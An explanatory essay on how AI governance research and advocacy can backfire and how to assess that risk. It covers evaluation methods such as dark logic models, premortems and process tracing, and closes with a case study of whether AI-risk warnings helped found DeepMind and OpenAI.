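# When AI Governance Research and Advocacy Backfire, and How to Assess the Risk

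## What AI governance work is and how it can backfire

AI governance work is the effort to shape how companies and governments build, use and regulate artificial intelligence. It includes research, advising officials, training policy staff, lobbying and public campaigning. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance broadly, to cover the norms, laws, processes, politics and institutions, both inside and outside government, that will affect what AI does to society.

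Most people who do this work hope to make AI less dangerous or to spread its benefits more widely. Sometimes they achieve nothing, and sometimes they may do harm by their own standards. A strict law in one country could push development into another with weaker rules, or a campaign could rouse opponents who would otherwise have ignored the subject. The work has backfired when it leaves the outcome further from its goal than if it had not been done.

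### Who does the work and who pays for it

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that studies AI policy and standards, international governance, and "compute governance", meaning rules that govern AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. The Horizon Fellowship trains specialists in AI and other new technologies and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a campaign group. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found a job advertisement in which ARI said it planned to become "one of the major players influencing AI policy". These categories overlap a good deal. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had registered its first federal lobbyist shortly before.

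ARI's co-founder said in 2023 that he was funding the group himself, which made it unusual. Much of the field's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It first funded IAPS through another think tank, Rethink Priorities. In 2025 it recommended a further $11.5 million for IAPS over two years, according to the grant notice copied in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

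The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running tally from 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. The next largest funder on the list, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is larger than the $330 million that Matsakis reported it had spent on AI in all the years up to October 2023. It is also a big part of the grantmaker's budget, which Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts at just over $1 billion across all causes.

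These figures are best guesses from public information, and they cover technical safety research as well as governance, so they overstate the money for policy work. They are still a useful guide to which funders matter. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of what the listed funders gave in 2025. Its expected share for 2026 is a little over half, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give far more. Individual governance grants are modest by comparison. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, gave a usual range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Opponents of AI regulation have used the field's dependence on one donor to attack it.

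### Backfire and three results that resemble it

Open Philanthropy begins its account of AI governance with a success in nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced a law to fund the dismantling of those weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

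How much of that was due to the report depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had done the work. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". But Carter recalled, in a book written with William Perry, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme at the time of the briefing. Some version of the law might have passed anyway, in which case the report deserves credit only for any difference it made to the timing or text.

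A claim that governance work caused harm requires the same comparison, which people often skip. In an invented case, a campaign wins a law requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a government office. Without the law, the office would have learned of 60 incidents in the following year.

| Result | Incidents the office learns of | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60 | Companies report what they would have reported anyway |
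| Side effect on something else | 90 | Reporting improves, but the paperwork leads two small firms to sell themselves to a larger rival |
| Gain smaller than its cost | 63 | Ten people spent three years on the campaign and could have done more good elsewhere |
| Backfire | 40 | Company lawyers tell engineers to stop looking for problems that the firm would have to report |

Suppose the office had learned of only 30 incidents in the year before the law. The last row would still be a backfire, because wider use of AI would otherwise have raised the count to 60. But a before-and-after comparison would make it look like progress, since the count rose from 30 to 40. Such a comparison can also make a helpful project look bad when the whole situation is getting worse.

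The four results also call for different responses. A campaign whose gain was too small should move its staff to more useful work. A campaign with a bad side effect may be able to keep the law and exempt small firms. If a campaign backfired, not running it would have been better, even if the work had been free.

Real projects mix these results. The reporting law, for example, might improve what officials know but also provoke companies into funding its repeal. Sign risk is the chance that the overall effect is negative. Open Philanthropy uses the term "sign uncertainty", and has encountered it more often in governance than in its grants for technical research. One of its examples is tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. In such cases, the funder is unsure whether a project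 would do good even if it succeeded. In its worked example, a one-in-five chance of serious harm halves the value of a grant. Open Philanthropy responded to this uncertainty by favouring research into which goals are worth pursuing, along with training and career support for people who might pursue them.

### Harm needs a yardstick

People can agree on every fact about what a campaign caused and still disagree about whether it did harm. If a campaign delayed the next generation of AI models by a year, someone who thinks safety research needs more time would see a success, while someone who expects the models to speed up medicine would see a year of avoidable deaths.

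One person can apply both yardsticks and find that they conflict. The podcast host Rob Wiblin described such a conflict in a 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. People worried about AI systems escaping human control will probably want few developers under tight rules, while people worried about a small group using AI to seize power will want the technology in many hands. Wiblin regarded both worries as legitimate. A licensing law that cut the number of leading developers from ten to three would help with the first danger but worsen the second.

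A project's own stated aim is a sensible starting point for judging whether it backfired. If a group campaigned for stricter rules and the rules became laxer as a result, its work backfired, whether or not stricter rules were a good idea. An assessor may fairly apply another standard, such as economic growth or civil liberties, provided they say when they are doing so. They are then making a different complaint, that the group achieved its aim and the aim was harmful.

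However, a group may have several stated aims, each a means to the next. It may want a bill to pass because the bill will bring more safety testing, and want more testing because that should lower the risk of catastrophe. The bill could pass and still lead to less testing or a higher risk of catastrophe. Each aim is also harder to assess than the one before it. Anyone can check whether a bill passed, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe may stay unknown for decades. Any judgment about whether the work backfired should therefore specify the aim.

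### Karnofsky on the odds of doing good

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before joining the AI company Anthropic in 2025, doubts that people in the field can be confident whether their work helps or harms. Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). Near the end, Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined AI project could be 60 per cent confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky answered, and he predicted that the figure would move closer to just over 50 per cent as people learned more.

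A few minutes later, Karnofsky said that most things that touch policy shift the balance between concentrated and dispersed control over AI, and "therefore have a high chance of being negative". By a high chance, Karnofsky meant one "approaching 50%", so the claim is that policy work is nearly as likely to do harm as not, rather than that it usually does harm. Karnofsky still called AI safety a great cause to work in.

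Some of the reasons are specific to AI. In global health, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but any goal in AI is opposed by some coalition, which may harden its position in response. Small blunders also matter. Karnofsky had heard many stories of people who did good safety work but badly annoyed one important person. It is also unsafe to give a government new powers and decide later how they should be used, since nobody knows who will hold office by then.

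Karnofsky works for a company that AI rules would bind, and is married to its president. These ties are less troubling because he applied the same argument to work that AI companies do themselves. He argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, might give people a false sense of security or draw effort away from an approach that would have worked.

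The near-even odds depend heavily on the period considered. Karnofsky was judging work by its effect on the whole future of humanity, over billions of years, and said that handing out bed nets against malaria would also be very close to 50/50 by that standard. When Wiblin proposed judging the work in hindsight, 20 to 50 years from now, Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 became more reasonable as the scope shrank. His remark is therefore poor evidence that AI governance is unusually harmful over the periods that an evaluation can cover. It also rests on his long experience of making grants, not on a count of good and bad projects. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI policy in the US government* gives a milder warning about the nearer future, rating government jobs as more likely to cause accidental harm than most other routes into AI governance.

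The field as a whole can have good odds of helping even if each project's odds are nearly even. Wiblin asked about doubling every kind of AI safety work at once, and Karnofsky thought the odds would probably be better than 51/49, because errors cancel out over a large number of attempts. For example, if 10,000 independent projects each have a 51 per cent chance of adding one unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of removing one, the total is positive about 98 times in 100, compared with about 54 times in 100 for 100 such projects.

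But the projects have to be independent, and in AI governance they are not. Many have the same funder and the same audience of a few hundred officials, and they are based on the same assumptions about which goals are worth pursuing. If one of those assumptions is wrong, adding projects will compound the mistake.

### An old argument against reform

Opponents of reform have long argued that it will achieve the opposite of what reformers want. The economist Albert Hirschman called this argument the perversity thesis in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which traces it over two centuries. He distinguished it from the futility thesis, that reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), based on the book's first chapter, follows the perversity thesis from Edmund Burke, who predicted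 in 1790 that the French pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy, to nineteenth-century critics who said that English poor relief created paupers. Charles Murray made much the same case against American welfare in 1984.

The argument suits people who cannot attack a popular goal directly, because they can endorse the goal and say that the proposed means will defeat it. Few opponents of an AI safety law will say that safety is bad, and it is much easier to say that the law will make AI less safe.

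Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but thought they occur much less often than people claim. More commonly, a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts, for example, may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase deaths. One of Hirschman's own cases was a 1936 Colombian land reform that aimed to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, it led landowners to evict their tenants instead. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that the law's critics had defamed it, and that it had done a fair amount of good.

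The lecture also gives a reason to expect perverse effects to be rare. Governments mostly make policy in small, repeated steps, so they notice when something is going wrong and correct it. This is only partly reassuring for AI governance, because governments can revise a reporting rule several times but may not get a second attempt at a decision that sets off a race between two countries.

Recognising a stock argument does not refute it, as Hirschman later conceded in a passage quoted in the Mises Review, a hostile libertarian journal. Some charges of perversity are true, but the people who make them seldom check. According to *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), which looks at recent objections to reform, the three theses sometimes have evidence behind them but are often "evidence-free speculations".

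Reformers have a stock argument of their own, that disaster will follow unless everyone acts immediately, whatever the consequences. In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman advised them to give it up. Many people in AI governance argue this way, and their claims of success deserve the same scrutiny as their opponents' claims of backfire. Both kinds of claim need evidence of what the work changed.

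Imagining a harm does not meet that standard. The same essay describes an American proposal to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages. Someone circulated a memo listing everything that might go wrong: fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. The list was long and each item was believable, but it gave little idea of how many fathers would do any of these things.

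## Listing possible harms before a project starts

The child-support memo was weak because nobody had attached any evidence to it. A list of possible harms becomes useful when each harm comes with a theory of harm, meaning the steps that would lead to it, and a way to check whether those steps are happening. The assessor should write the theory of harm before gathering evidence, while there is still time to change the project.

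### Why ordinary evaluations miss harm

Most evaluations start from the project's own account of how it will succeed. For a think tank's report, the expected steps might be that congressional staff read it, a member of Congress drafts a bill from it, and the bill passes. The evaluator then checks whether each step happened. This account includes no opponents, so the evaluator has no reason to look for any. Brandon Youker, an American evaluation scholar, accepts such accounts as a way for organisations to monitor their own programmes, but warns that relying on them alone leads to "partial stories".

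Evaluators can also miss harms because they usually talk to people the project can introduce them to, such as its staff, its funder and the officials it advised. A lobbyist who used the report to raise money against AI rules is unlikely to be among them. Evaluations also tend to end with the grant. A two-year grant, like the one Coefficient Giving recommended for IAPS in 2025, can easily end before a law the work led to takes effect.

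An ordinary evaluation can still catch a project that worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* gives the example of Achievement for All, a British school improvement programme. A trial found that it had adverse effects on academic results, including progress in reading. The evaluators noticed because they were already measuring reading, but they could have missed harm to outcomes they were not measuring.

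Few evaluators plan to look for harms other than a worsening of the outcomes a programme is meant to improve. *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) checked the plans of 43 studies backed since 2010 by the main British funder of public health evaluations. Fourteen plans did not mention harm, 17 considered only whether the programme might worsen those outcomes, and 12 looked for other harms. Only one of the 43 set out to learn how a harm would come about.

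### Dark logic

Chris Bonell had seen the problem first-hand when he led the evaluation of the Young People's Development Programme, which gave English teenagers aged 13 to 15 extra education, arts, sport and mentoring to try to reduce pregnancies, drug use and school exclusions. The evaluators compared 27 sites with 27 similar areas without the programme. Pregnancies were nearly four times as common among girls who took part, and truancy was more than twice as common. The sites had not been chosen at random and many teenagers dropped out of the study, so the evaluators concluded only that the programme was "at best ineffective and probably harmful".

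They could not say why, because they had not written down any ideas about harm in advance and so had not collected the data to test them. Interviews later suggested part of an explanation. The government had set targets for recruiting teenagers but was less strict about how sites ran the programme. Some sites met their targets by taking pupils whose schools sent them on day release in place of lessons. Those pupils may have come to see themselves as troublemakers.

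Bonell and colleagues proposed that evaluators work out such explanations beforehand, in what they called a dark logic model. The evaluator first writes the ordinary model of how the project should succeed, then questions each of its assumptions. To identify possible harms, the evaluator can consider how people will respond to the incentives the project creates, such as those recruitment targets. The evaluator can also study similar projects, ideally including one that worked and one that did damage. For example, an American programme that had reduced teenage pregnancies did not select teenagers for their risky behaviour, and this difference might have warned the English evaluators about labelling. People with local knowledge can also help. Managers at the youth agencies could have told the evaluators that staff were anxious about recruitment and that many saw the programme mainly as a way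 to pay for existing work.

Evaluators can use the finished model to decide which data to collect. In policy work, it is also worth naming an indicator for each step, because there is seldom a comparison group. Evaluators of the youth programme could use 27 other areas to estimate roughly what would have happened without it, but evaluators of a think tank's report can't observe what Congress would have done if the report had never come out.

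### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a quicker method. The leader briefs the team on a plan, then asks everyone to assume that the project has failed spectacularly. Team members spend a few minutes writing down why, including reasons they would normally be too polite to raise. They read these out one at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. In one session, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops that military planners used in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

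*The premortem*, a review of the evidence, describes a test with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. A panel of experts judged that teams using premortems found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This test is better than the 1989 experiment behind Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Klein's claim overstates the research because, as the review points out, the experiment counted the reasons people gave and did not assess their quality.

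People find it harder to imagine their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, on tasks such as predicting basketball results or meeting a health goal. Some participants imagined failing, while others imagined succeeding, imagined an unspecified result, or were not asked to imagine anything. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, but it also led participants to blame more of the result on luck and other things outside their control. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. A think tank might likewise list an election that goes against it and a rich opponent, but leave out the risk that it drafts a clause badly.

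Participants in a premortem also explain only why a project failed, but a campaign for a law could succeed completely and still do harm. The leader can address this by announcing instead that the law passed and that, five years later, AI is more dangerous than it would have been without the law.

### Evaluation that ignores the goals

Dark logic and premortems can find only harms that somebody thinks of in advance. In 1972, the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation as a way to catch the rest. The evaluator does not know the project's goals and looks for whatever effects it had. Scriven took the idea from consumer magazines, whose testers judge a product without asking what the manufacturer intended. *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) reduces the method to four tasks: choose which effects to examine without referring to the goals, find out what happened,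 decide whether the project could have caused it, and judge whether it was good, bad or neutral.

The main drawback of goal-free evaluation is that it usually happens after a project has started. *What, How, and Why?* (Youker, 2019) compared 12 goal-free evaluations, 11 of which took place during or after the project. Eleven of the 12 also supplemented an ordinary evaluation. Ten used loosely structured interviews, typically with participants, their families and staff. In policy work, an evaluator who chose interviewees that way would miss the project's opponents.

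It is also impossible to keep the evaluator from knowing the project's goal when the project is a report whose title makes that goal obvious. Youker describes a looser version in which evaluators may know the goals but give them no special weight. For a policy report, the evaluator could first ask congressional staff on both sides what had changed in AI policy over the past year, and only later ask whether the report had anything to do with it.

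Setting a project's goals aside also removes the most convenient standard for judging harm. Scriven compared a project's effects with the needs of the people affected. Youker considers that step unnecessary and drops it. Someone still has to decide which effects count as bad, though, and in AI policy people will disagree about that.

Forecasting harms beforehand and searching for surprises afterwards work well together. *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 mitigation measures matter* describes a process that does both, devised by the evaluation scholar Jabeen. The evaluator sets out what the programme is meant to achieve and forecasts its likely unintended effects, then later identifies which of these occurred and tries to understand any effects nobody forecast.

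### A worked example: a report urging licences

Suppose a think tank plans to publish a report on 1 March 2027 urging Congress to require a federal licence for developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Developers would need the licence if they trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The think tank expects congressional staff to turn the report into a bill, and a new regulator to refuse licences to developers with poor safety practices. Its stated aim is to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

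At each step of this plan, the think tank asks who else would act and what they would do. It reads about licensing in other industries and talks to small developers, a trade association and the staff of a state legislator. It identifies three chains of harm that seem serious enough to watch.

**Organised opposition.** AI companies and investors that used to lobby separately see the licence as a threat to their business, so they set up a joint group and quote the report in its fundraising letters. The group fights every AI bill in Congress, including a modest incident-reporting bill that would otherwise have passed. That bill fails, so the government learns of fewer accidents than if the think tank had published nothing.

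**Only large firms can meet the rule.** The licence requires outside audits, a secure data centre and a legal team. Suppose these cost $5 million a year whatever the size of the developer. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Smaller developers sell their businesses or stop building frontier models. Measured against the think tank's aim, which was safety and not competition, this is only a side effect. It becomes a backfire if the regulator comes to depend on the two or three remaining companies for expertise and treats them leniently as a result.

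**A weak rule that replaces a stronger one.** Suppose one state already requires outsiders to test each frontier model before release. Large developers publicly support a federal licence, then lobby over its requirements. Negotiators reduce it to a form on which developers vouch for their own models, and they add a preemption clause, which overrides state laws on the same subject. The developers get their licences and stop the outside tests, but an ordinary evaluation would count the law's passage as a success.

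| Chain | Early indicator | When to check | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised opposition | Lobbying filings, advertisements or fundraising letters attack the licensing proposal | 1 August 2027, once lobbying reports for April to June are public | Opponents had fixed their budget and targets before they heard of the report, and changed neither afterwards |
| Rule only large firms can meet | Small developers expect a licence to cost more than 5 per cent of their revenue | 15 January 2027, while the report is still a draft | Small developers expect it to cost less than 1 per cent, and the final law adds nothing to the cost |
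| Weak rule replaces a stronger one | A bill combines a licence with preemption and leaves out outside testing | 1 March 2028, or as soon as a licensing bill appears | The final law leaves state rules in force, or requires testing at least as strict |

The cut-offs of 5 and 1 per cent are arbitrary, but the think tank should still set them before it asks the developers, or it will be tempted to accept any answer. In February, it should also record what its opponents are already saying and spending, so it can compare this with the August filings.

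The last column matters more than the second because each chain needs all its steps, so a result that breaks one step rules out that route to harm. The appearance of an indicator is much less conclusive. The companies might have attacked licensing even without the report, and finding out whether the report caused the attack takes further work.

Some of these checks can improve the report before anyone reads it. If the January answers are bad, the think tank can propose audits that cost less for smaller developers. It can also state that a federal licence should be a minimum that states may exceed. This is easy to add and makes it harder for negotiators to cite the report in support of preemption.

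### How the method fails

A conscientious team could easily list 40 possible harms. If the causal chain behind each one has three steps, that makes 120 things to monitor, and a think tank with one part-time evaluator will probably monitor none of them. *Evaluating unintended consequences* notes that setting priorities may become particularly hard once an evaluation includes unintended effects. A sensible rule is to keep a harm on the list only if it is serious, somebody can describe how it would happen, and the evidence would arrive in time to change a decision.

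A shorter list can also fail if nobody says how to check for each harm. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* (Cook, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2018) described a planned trial in Greater Manchester of volunteers who would advise their neighbours about drinking and help them challenge alcohol licences. The researchers used dark logic to list about a dozen harms, including that volunteers recovering from addiction might relapse or that neighbours might shun volunteers as do-gooders. But the plan did not give each harm its own measure. The trial's main analysis later estimated that alcohol-related hospital admissions rose by 13.4 per cent, with a range from a 3.3 per cent fall to a 30.1 per cent rise. The researchers concluded that the programme had no measurable effect. If the rise was real, it would be hard to tell from the list which harm caused it.

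A written list of possible harms could leak. Miller and Rosenblum, who had used pre-mortems on American defence strategies, warned in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017) that the results could reach the press or Congress, or help a plan's opponents inside the government. They therefore ran their sessions in a trusted group and kept no written record. But a theory of harm needs a record, because without one a team can later believe it predicted whatever happened. The think tank could instead leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator who agrees to keep it private.

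Miller and Rosenblum also warned that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan, and that a plan with very little risk may also have little upside. For example, a licensing report with everything that might annoy someone removed would probably be unpersuasive.

Bonell and colleagues point out that people who hear about a possible harm may start to over-report it. Asking a trade association whether the licensing report made it more hostile could prompt it to say yes, so it is better for an evaluator to begin with filings and other existing records.

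Lists also go out of date. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*, which sets out a dark logic model for treating hospital patients in their own homes, says such models need updating as research and practice change. For example, a chain about a bill in Congress may need rewriting after an election.

Even good evidence of harm may change nothing. Bonell and colleagues cite Scared Straight, which takes young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Studies have consistently found it harmful, but it still runs widely. The think tank should therefore write down, beside each indicator, what it will do if the indicator appears and who will decide.

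## Testing whether the work caused the harm

Suppose that, as the think tank feared, several AI companies have formed a joint group by August 2027 to fight its licensing proposal. The think tank now has to find out whether its report provoked them.

### Why policy offers few clean comparisons

A drug trial can leave half its patients untreated for comparison, but an evaluator of advocacy has only one Congress to study. Comparing one campaign with another is not much more reliable. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) describes two huge American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Both took more than a decade and had plenty of money and broad coalitions. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles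 and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, so an evaluator who credited the health campaign's tactics could easily be wrong.

Many people contributed to the health law, from academics who studied hospital costs to organisers who campaigned for progressive candidates. Harms can have many contributors too. If ten groups call for AI licences and the industry organises against them, each group may be right that the other nine would have provoked the same reaction, but the ten together may still have had an effect. An assessor has to decide whether to assess one project or the whole field, because the answers can differ.

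Delays make it harder to tell whether the work caused the harm. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous when it passed, but it gradually unravelled over the following years. Campaigners had great success in the courts in the 1970s, until the targets of their lawsuits built their own organisations and learned to push back. When opponents act years after a campaign, they may be reacting to it or to later events.

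Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy depends on trained judgement, and that funders should judge whole organisations over long periods instead of single projects. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and said that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success". People can overinterpret disasters in the same way. A reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which had published Teles and Schmitt's article, argued that advocacy evaluation can be rigorous.

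Anyone investigating harm needs a way to study a single event, because a well-run group with an excellent reputation can still do serious damage with one report. Judging whole organisations suits a funder choosing whom to support, but it works less well for finding harm.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case. The assessor first lists rival explanations. The companies may have formed their joint lobbying group because of the report, because of a bill in a large state, or because they had wanted one for years. Two of these reasons may also have worked together. If the assessor leaves out the true explanation, the others will look stronger than they are. A common mistake is to investigate one explanation thoroughly and the others only briefly.

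The assessor then asks what evidence each explanation would have left behind. Some evidence is nearly useless, while some could almost settle the matter.

| Test | Example for the claim that the report provoked the group | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Newspapers that company executives read covered the report | Claim slightly more likely | Claim slightly less likely |
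| Hoop | At least one founder of the group knew of the report before they formed it | Claim survives, but is not much stronger | Claim almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | A private email from a founder proposes the group as a response to the report | Claim very likely true | Claim only a little weaker, since people often don't write such things down |
| Doubly definitive | Full minutes of the founders' meetings give the report as the deciding reason | Claim very likely true, and rivals very likely false | Claim almost certainly false, if the minutes are complete |

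Evaluators seldom have evidence of the doubly definitive kind, as the methods website BetterEvaluation points out. Most evidence falls somewhere between the four types, so the assessor still has to work out how far each piece should change their mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If C is the claim and E is the evidence, then:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

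P(C) is the prior, the probability the assessor gives the claim before seeing the evidence. P(C | E) is the probability they should give it afterwards.

Suppose the assessor starts with a prior of 0.30 that the report provoked the group, then finds that the group's first press release attacks the report. They estimate that the probability of such an attack was 0.9 if the report provoked the group and 0.4 if it didn't, because a group that formed for other reasons might still attack a prominent report. In 100 cases with this prior, the report would have provoked the group in 30, and the press release would attack the report in 27 of those. It would also attack the report in 28 of the other 70 cases. The report therefore provoked the group in 27 of the 55 cases with a hostile press release, which raises the assessor's probability to about 0.49.

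The claim is now much more probable than it was, but still slightly more likely to be false than true. If the press release had not attacked the report, the probability would have fallen to about 0.07, using the same figures.

The strength of evidence for a claim depends on how much better it fits that claim than it fits rival explanations. Evidence that fits a claim fairly well can still count against it if it fits a rival explanation better. Weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Four independent pieces as strong as the press release would raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.92, but ten news stories that quote the press release add almost nothing to it.

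The probabilities are guesses, and working them out for every document would be tedious. Doing so for the two or three most important ones is still worthwhile, because it forces people who disagree to say exactly where. In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) apply a version of the method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana and argue that explicit criteria for evidence make evaluators less prone to favour what they already believe.

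### The charge that warnings created the AI labs

The best-known charge of backfire in this field is that people who warned about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, helped to create the companies now trying to build it. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes this case at length in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine. The essay is mainly about the rationalists, a community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Landau-Taylor argues that these groups persuaded software entrepreneurs that such AI was possible and immensely powerful, which inspired the entrepreneurs to try to build it.

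Landau-Taylor also recalls raising this danger with two rationalist leaders in 2013. Both agreed it was plausible, but neither seemed especially interested. This account dates from 12 years later and appears in an essay that vindicates its author. Even if it is accurate, it is only evidence that people foresaw the harm, which does not show that they caused it.

The rival explanation is that advances in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, attracted commercial money that would have produced similar labs anyway. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto built a network that was surprisingly good at recognising objects in pictures, then auctioned themselves to technology companies. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that bidding between Google, Microsoft and China's Baidu reached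 $44 million. These companies were paying for a technique that already worked, and they probably would have wanted it without Yudkowsky's warnings.

Both explanations could be partly right, because the charge combines several claims. Advocates may have led someone to found a lab that otherwise wouldn't exist, only caused it to be founded a few years earlier, or changed how it operates, for example by getting its founders to adopt safety rules. The evidence on each claim differs between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

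### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010. Legg was already giving talks about superintelligence. He ended one, at a futurist meeting in London on Halloween 2009, with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which Wood (2009) described two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. At least one founder therefore already belonged to the circles where the warnings spread, so it would be misleading to say that outside advocates persuaded him.

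The advocates' most concrete contribution was introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligent machines, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them to Thiel, according to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, and Metz and colleagues call him DeepMind's first major investor.

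This is nearly conclusive evidence that advocates helped DeepMind find its first funding, but much weaker evidence that DeepMind would not have existed without them. Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel, so he might have found another way to reach him.

On the other hand, few people were interested in AI in 2010. Another review of Mallaby's book says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian, and stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. By then Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Thiel would have been hard to replace in 2010 but easier to replace two years later. The introduction therefore probably brought DeepMind forward by a year or two, and there is some chance that without it the founders would have given up while they waited.

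Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, a critical early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn disputed a similar claim in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Worries about AI affected DeepMind's character. When it was for sale, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any human-level AI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google, so money was not all they cared about.

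### OpenAI

The best evidence is on OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against his co-founder Sam Altman made many of their early emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later, he proposed a lab that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

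Emails from before the lab existed are better evidence than speeches its founders gave afterwards. But Altman was writing to a rich man who already feared AI, and may have chosen his words to suit him. Suppose two people start with a prior of 0.5 that fear of dangerous AI was one of Altman's real reasons, and both think he had a 0.6 chance of writing such an email if it was. The first thinks he had a 0.1 chance of writing it otherwise, so should end up at about 0.86. The second thinks flattery was quite likely and puts that chance at 0.4, so should end up at 0.60.

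Musk's fear of DeepMind is better documented. In February 2016, he privately told a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. The fear seems to have begun with Hassabis. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch in about 2012 at which Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape the Earth's dangers. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

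Landau-Taylor emphasises a different route. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and months later they helped found OpenAI. The claim fits the order of events, so it passes a hoop test. But Altman does not mention the conference in his first email, and gives Google's lead as the reason to act.

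Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. But Metz and colleagues place the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and by then Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. The quarrel at the party therefore did not start the project, though it may have made Musk more determined, or Page may have used the word earlier.

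Musk also had a reason to stress his concern for humanity, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Arab News reported that lawyers at the trial disputed how much AI safety mattered to him. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

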